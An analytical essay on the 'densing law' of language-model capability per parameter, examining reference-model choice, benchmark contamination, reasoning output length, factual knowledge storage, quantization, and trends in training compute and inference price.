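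The distortion is much larger when the older model is very big. In August 2026, Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of the 753B GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index. GLM-5.2 is 28 times as large, a gap of 4.8 doublings that should take 17 months to close at the law's rate, but it had been out for only a few months. The 1.7-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 was also a point ahead of Qwen3.8 27B and, going by the date in its name, came out the day before. That comparison shows only that DeepSeek's model gets much less out of each parameter, but treating it as growth over time would imply that density doubles every four hours.

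Inefficient large models distort the densing law less than they distort comparisons between pairs of models, because their low density keeps them out of the series of maximum densities. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was one of the best open models of 2024 but far from the densest.

### How much the rate depends on the reference models

Two researchers who sign as Benjamin and Lawrence called the densing law "very suspect" in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. One of their complaints is that the densing law team calibrated density with a family of tiny in-house models. The largest has 0.8B parameters, so an effective size of 12B is an extrapolation by a factor of 15. The team did check part of the extrapolation by fitting the curve from loss to score on models below 4B parameters, then using it to predict the scores of two models with tens of billions of parameters, with good results. This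 supports the loss-to-score curve but does not test whether reference models of that size would have the predicted loss.

The Progress Index shows how much can go wrong. Suppose we take K2 Horizon as the reference family. Its 3.7B and 7B models score 242 and 263, or about 23 points per doubling in size. Its 36B model scores 281 on Artificial Analysis's list, which works out at under 8 points per doubling from 7B. Gemma 4 31B, at 254, falls between the two smaller models and has an effective size of about 5B. Qwen3.8 27B, at 303, is above all three, so we have to extrapolate. The steeper slope gives it an effective size of 70B and the shallower one 266B, for a density of either 2.6 or 10. (The 36B model is a mixture of experts with 4B active parameters, which may be why it gains so little from its size.)

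The formula also has a hard limit. The reference models train on a fixed amount of data, so their loss can never fall below b·D₀^(−β), however large they are. A model with a lower loss than that has no effective size. When a model's loss is just above the limit, a tiny improvement in score produces an enormous increase in density.

The choice of baseline can affect the growth rate as well as the level. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) studied training compute instead of parameters and found that the same series of models can show exponential progress against one baseline and none against another. This happens when the advantage of a new method grows with scale.

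### Benchmarks, selection and reasoning

The Tsinghua team acknowledges the problem of contamination. Developers increasingly mix exercises that resemble benchmark questions into pretraining data, which raises scores without raising general ability. The team tried to limit this by testing only base models, but it concedes that many base models have now seen such data too, and it plans to use newly written tests. Contamination has probably grown over time, which would bias the estimated doubling time. A constant amount would raise every model's measured density but would not change the doubling time.

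The law also tracks a maximum, and the maximum of a larger group tends to be higher even if nothing improves. A rough calculation suggests this effect is modest. If densities typically vary by a factor of two either way and models do not improve over time, the best of 50 models would be about twice as dense as the best of five, which is one extra doubling. Under the law, density doubles 7.4 times between February 2023 and April 2025, and removing one doubling would lengthen the doubling time from 3.5 months to about 4.1.

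*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the score that only the top 2% of models of a given size exceed, so that the result doesn't depend on a single best model. For recent 13B models, this score is about 94% on the hardest level of MATH but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Small models can already score close to the maximum on MATH, but larger models still do clearly better on MMLU-Pro, so a model's density will depend on which test is used.

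In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, measured how fast benchmark scores rise at a fixed model size. Scores rose by 2 percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, 0.8 on MMLU-Pro and 0.6 on MMLU, but hardly at all on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. Li also tested 100 open models on a new set of obscure factual questions. If the densing law applied to these questions, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 15 points a year. It rose by 1.6 points a year, too little to distinguish from zero.

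Li called this a falsification of the law. Benjamin and Lawrence reran an earlier version of the analysis with 96 models and confirmed that accuracy was flat, but they argued that the law was never meant to cover the recall of rare facts. They are right that one kind of test can't refute a trend on others. But capability per parameter has no single growth rate, because a doubling time holds only for a particular mix of tests.

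The mismatch between base models and reasoning models makes the law harder to extend to 2026, because the small models that now set records are reasoning models. On its model page, *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, IFM reports all results at high reasoning effort and recommends allowing at least 32,768 output tokens. With reasoning on, K2 Horizon 7B scores one point higher on the Progress Index than Qwen3.8 27B does with reasoning off. Qwen3.8 27B came out three weeks earlier. By the pair method, this is a fourfold gain in density, but much of it probably comes from the extra computation used to answer. The Tsinghua team anticipated this problem and suggested replacing parameters in the definition of density with the computation a model uses to answer.

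Benjamin and Lawrence also asked whether the law might simply reflect developers using more and more compute to train small models. They accused the team of "statistical tricks" but gave no details, so that charge is hard to assess.

### The team's interest in small models

The densing law comes from a team that also develops small models. Its MiniCPM series, made with OpenBMB, is designed for phones and other devices, and a law that predicts rapid gains for small models is good publicity for the series. One MiniCPM model, MiniCPM-3-4B, was among the densest in the preprint. The result doesn't depend on that model, though, because Google's Gemma 2 9B reached about the same density a few months earlier.

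An independent estimate gives a similar rate. *Small models, big threats* (2026) used scores from a public leaderboard and found that the model size needed for an average score of 0.35 fell about tenfold in a year, or halved every 3.6 months. This estimate doesn't use a reference family or MiniCPM extrapolation, but it depends on the chosen score, and public leaderboards have their own contamination problems.

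### What happens if the scaling exponent changes

The densing law starts from the hypothesis that fully trained models made the same way have the same density, whatever their size. Density would then be a property of a training method, and one number would describe a whole model family. But this conflicts with the researchers' suggestion that developers make progress by raising the exponent α in the scaling law.

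To see why, leave out the data term and write the reference family's loss as a·N^(−α₀). A new method that makes every parameter worth ρ old ones has a loss of a·(ρN)^(−α₀). The exponent is unchanged, and the density is ρ at every size. Now suppose that the new method raises the exponent to α₁ and leaves a alone. The effective size is the N_eff that solves

a·N_eff^(−α₀) = a·N^(−α₁)

so N_eff = N^(α₁/α₀), and

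density = N^(α₁/α₀ − 1)

This grows with N, so a large model is denser than a small one from the same family. The highest density at any date therefore depends partly on the sizes developers released.

If a higher exponent alone produced the law's 7.4 doublings in 26 months for a 7B model, the exponent must have risen by about 23%. By the formula above, the doubling time over the same period would then be 3.8 months for a 1B model and 3.1 months for a 100B model. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties, but this estimate assumes that *a* stayed the same. If *a* rose too, a small model might gain almost nothing from the new method while a large one gained a lot.

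Experiments give mixed evidence on whether exponents change. Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, and compared them with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so changing the design altered the exponent. But removing the main refinements made to Transformers since 2017 barely changed it. The models in the densing study are nearly all Transformers, so architectural refinements alone probably would not make density depend much on size. Better training data might, but the experiments did not test that.

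## What a parameter count leaves out: knowledge, output length and training

Two models of the same size can differ in how their developers trained them, how much they write before answering and how many facts they store. Comparing a new small model with an old large one mixes these differences. Changing one thing while keeping the size, or even the whole model, fixed is more informative.

### Same size, different training

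Qwen2.5 32B scores 26 on version 2 of the Intelligence Index, and the model that DeepSeek made from it by distilling R1 scores 41. Both started from the same pretrained model and have the same number of parameters, so all of the improvement came from training. In Epoch AI's list, the score on GPQA Diamond rises from 47% to 62%, but the score on MMLU-Pro rises only from 70% to 74%. The gain on MMLU-Pro isn't always this small, since the same treatment added ten points at 14B.

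To distill R1, DeepSeek had it write solutions to many problems, with all the intermediate reasoning, and kept the good ones. The smaller model then learned to predict this text token by token, as it had learned from ordinary documents in pretraining. Few documents on the web show somebody trying an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again, so the solutions gave the model many examples of something it had rarely seen.

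R1 itself learned to reason mostly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This works badly on problems that the model almost never solves. If a small model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has a 0.16% chance of getting at least one success to learn from in 16 attempts. A large model that solves the same problem once in ten attempts has an 81% chance, and its solution can then go into the small model's training data.

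Small models may therefore depend on large ones, because someone has to train a large model before a small one can learn these skills with little compute. The dependence is only partial, since Qwen trained QwQ-32B mainly with reinforcement learning and scored 48, seven points more than DeepSeek got by distillation at the same size.

Developers don't always disclose which other models' outputs they trained on, but shared mistakes can reveal it. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li compared models' answers to obscure questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Models from different companies almost never gave the same wrong answer, but Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same one as GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Mistral and Qwen-Max on between 36% and 50% of the questions it and each of them both missed. Li thinks ERNIE probably learned from the outputs of several models, although the number of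 shared questions per pair is small.

Developers can also train a small model on far more text than would be efficient for its size. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that distillation and such overtraining can make a model ten times cheaper to run, in exchange for 10 to 100 times as much training computation. The density formula compares every model with reference models trained on a fixed amount of data, so training a model on more text raises its measured density. Some of the growth in capability per parameter therefore comes from using more computation in training.

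### Same model, reasoning on and off

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis published several small models' scores on version 4.0 of the index, along with the number of tokens each model generated. Producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so the last column of the table is 2 × active parameters × output tokens. This estimate excludes the computation needed to read the questions.

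| Model | Reasoning | Score | Output tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | on | 42 | 98 million | 5.3 × 10^18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | on | 39 | 39 million | 2.4 × 10^18 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | off | 37 | 25 million | 1.4 × 10^18 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | on | 37 | 100 million | 0.6 × 10^18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | off | 32 | 7.1 million | 0.4 × 10^18 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | on | 31 | 73 million | 0.6 × 10^18 |

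With reasoning, Qwen3.5 27B scores 5 points higher and produces about four times as much output, while Gemma 4 31B scores 7 points higher and produces 5.5 times as much. Neither model's parameter count changes.

Longer output can also make up for having fewer active parameters. Gemma 4 26B-A4B with reasoning scores about the same as Gemma 4 31B without it. It uses about an eighth as many parameters for each token but writes ten times as many tokens, so the two need similar amounts of computation. They also take up similar amounts of memory, so this trade doesn't help meet a limit on total parameters.

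Adding total parameters raises the index surprisingly little. The 397B version of Qwen3.5 scores 45, three points more than the 27B version, so nearly 15 times as many parameters were worth less than turning reasoning on. (The larger model uses only 17B parameters for each token, which probably holds it back.)

Still, long outputs explain only part of small models' progress since 2025. Gemma 3 27B, which has no reasoning mode, scores 10. Gemma 4 31B scores 32 with reasoning off and 39 with it on, so 22 of the 29 points gained don't require reasoning mode. Some of those 22 may still be due to reasoning training, because a model trained to check its work may do so a little even with reasoning off.

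Low reasoning effort gives Qwen3.8 27B about half of the improvement it gets from the highest setting. According to Artificial Analysis' *小型开放权重 AI 模型比较(4B-40B)*, the model scores 262 on the Progress Index with reasoning off, 283 at low effort, 290 at medium and 303 at the highest setting.

On long tasks with tools, writing more may not help a model. The 2025 year-end edition of Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* compared the number of tokens models used on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, with their results. Models that wrote more did not reliably do better, and the firm concluded that using tools well mattered more.

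### What small models know

Qwen3.5 27B matches GPT-5 at medium effort on version 4.0, but the two have different strengths. Qwen3.5 27B scores 55 on Artificial Analysis's index of agentic tasks, compared with 46 for GPT-5, but −42 on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge, compared with −10 for GPT-5.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced this test with 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Models answer without search or other tools, and their instructions are to admit ignorance rather than guess. The score is

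100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions

Partly correct answers and admissions of ignorance count as zero. The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore answered 49% of all questions incorrectly (81% of the remaining 61%) and scored about −10.

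This score reflects both knowledge and caution. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers to just 26% of the rest, so it scored about −6. That is higher than GPT-5's score, even though GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly.

So part of Qwen3.5 27B's deficit could come from guessing. But correct and incorrect answers can't add up to more than 100%, so a model with a score of −42 can have at most 29% correct, ten points below GPT-5 at high effort. The 397B version of Qwen3.5 scores −30, which allows at most 35%. The year-end review by Artificial Analysis reports that, for open models in general, accuracy rises reliably with total parameters, while the hallucination rate depends much less on size. Developers can probably train a small model to guess less, but that won't increase its knowledge.

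Reasoning doesn't add many facts either. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li tested 30 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised accuracy on obscure facts by 2.3 points on average, with individual results ranging from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. The benefit disappeared on the most obscure questions, as we would expect if reasoning helps a model retrieve facts but can't supply ones it never stored.

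### How many facts fit in a parameter

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured storage directly by training models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, so a model could learn these facts only by memorizing them. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so each one takes log₂(67,200) ≈ 16 bits to store, and all five facts take about 47 bits.

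Models that saw each fact 1,000 times in training stored about 2 bits per parameter, with little difference between designs. At that rate, a 1-billion-parameter model can hold the biographies of about 40 million people. With only 100 exposures, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7B model could in principle hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Real models are probably far from this limit because the web repeats most facts much less often and surrounds them with junk. In their experiments, when seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token, much like putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of each article, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Better training could therefore let small models know more, although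 the flat trend in Bojie Li's data suggests this mostly hasn't happened yet.

The experiments also complicate the case for heavy quantization. Models lost no knowledge at 8 bits per parameter, but at 4 bits they kept only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. For 16 GB of memory, this gives:

| Precision | Parameters that fit | Knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 8B | 16 billion bits |
| 8 bits | 16B | 32 billion bits |
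| 4 bits | 32B | 22 billion bits |

For a given amount of memory, 8-bit weights store the most facts, but a 27B model at 4 bits seems to score highest on the Progress Index. The estimate of how many facts 4-bit weights can store comes from one quantization method and from small models that already held as many facts as they could, so it may be too pessimistic for current models.

Mixtures of experts store facts in all their parameters, including those they don't use for a given token. In the same experiments, an ordinary model could store only 1.3 times as much as a model with 32 experts and the same total size, even though the latter used 8.8% of its parameters for each token. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found the same pattern in released models. Among mixtures of experts, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in factual accuracy, while active parameters explain 41%. The total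 count therefore matters much more for knowledge than for the Intelligence Index.

Across the 93 models that Bojie Li used for calibration, size explains 91% of the variation in test scores. The fit is this close partly because the test excludes questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong. But SimpleQA, which other researchers wrote, gives nearly the same figure for the ten models with published scores. Li also used the relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15 trillion. The range is wide, but even its low end makes it unlikely that the best closed models are small.

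*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also found that capacity grows in proportion to model size, and concluded that models will need to look facts up in outside sources. AA-Omniscience and Bojie Li's test both exclude search tools, so neither shows how much of the gap a search engine would close. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs some knowledge to search well, for example to understand an abbreviation in the question. The model also has to notice that it doesn't know the answer. Qwen3.5 27B's score of −42 means it answered at least 42% of the questions wrongly despite its instructions, so it might often fail to search when it should.

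### Training computation and price

Efficiency can improve at very different rates depending on the resource. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a late 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares two Qwen models released about 7.5 months apart, the newer of which is more capable.

| | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
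| Total parameters | 72B | 30B | 2.4 times fewer |
| Training computation | 8.6 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^23 | 11 times less |
| Output tokens on the index | 8.5 million | 60 million | 7 times more |
| Cost of running the index | $3.40 | $38 | 11 times more |

The newer model was cheaper to train mainly because it uses about 3B parameters for each token instead of 72B. It is more expensive to run because it generates more text and providers charge more per token. Its output takes only about a third as much computation as the older model's, by the calculation used for the reasoning table, so the higher price does not reflect more computation.

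The main MIRI analysis estimates how quickly the training computation needed for a given Intelligence Index score falls. For each score level, it tracks the model that has reached that level with the least computation so far. The estimates range from a 2-fold reduction per year at one level to a 30,000-fold reduction at another. The weighted average, taken on a logarithmic scale, is 57-fold, and the median is 16-fold. The author expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

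Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the results. Shah argued that their developers had used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like rapid progress. Removing both models lowered the average only to 44 and left the median at 16. Shah then withdrew the objection but still thought the estimates were too high, because newer models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks and to reason at length. Shah also agreed that the older estimate of 3 times a year was too low.

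The outlier problem affects some score levels, even if it doesn't determine the median. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later with roughly a tenth of the computation, and a week is too short for better training methods to explain that difference.

Price has fallen more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that set a new record for score or price, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME. For open-weight models, it fell 4.6-fold and 4.7-fold. Any company can host an open model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a 3-fold yearly reduction to better algorithms,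 broadly defined to include better data and distillation.

The 90% range for that last figure on GPQA Diamond is 1.5 to 6.8. The estimate also depends on using only record-setting models. Across all open models, the cost fell 1.2-fold a year without the hardware adjustment, which can't be distinguished from no change.

These reductions are much smaller than those usually claimed for token prices. Artificial Analysis, for example, reports that the price per token for o1-level intelligence fell 128-fold during 2025. But cheaper tokens save less money if the model writes ten times as many. Gundlach and colleagues also found that when they held the price of a benchmark run constant, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast.

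None of these figures can be converted directly into a rate per parameter, such as the 11-fold yearly reduction that the densing law implies. Training computation is roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens, and the computation for an answer is roughly 2 × active parameters × output tokens. Neither formula includes total parameters, so a mixture of experts can lower both amounts without reducing its total parameters. Overtraining allows a smaller model but uses more training computation than an efficient run. Reasoning raises the score at a fixed size but uses more computation for each answer.

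*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of algorithmic progress, all about 3 to 4 times a year, including the one from Gundlach and colleagues. Another is Epoch AI's estimate that the training computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. It covers only pretraining and mostly earlier models, so it misses the gains from distillation and reasoning training. More recently, Epoch AI has warned that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

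### Checking the forecast for September 2026

The MIRI analysis included a forecast that can now be partly checked. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10^24 training operations. The analysis predicted that by September 29, 2026, some model would reach 65 with around 1.9 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth as many, with an 80% range of 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Shah's own central estimate was 3 × 10^23.

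The index has changed several times since then, but gpt-oss-120b allows a rough conversion because it scored between 60 and 65 on the old index and has 240 on the Progress Index. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, from spring 2026, has 260 in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, so it has probably passed DeepSeek's old level. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, the training took 6 × 3 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10^23 operations. This would be a sixth of DeepSeek's figure, within the forecast range but more than three times the central estimate. It would match the central estimate only if Alibaba had used about 11 trillion tokens. Another model may have reached the same level with less computation.
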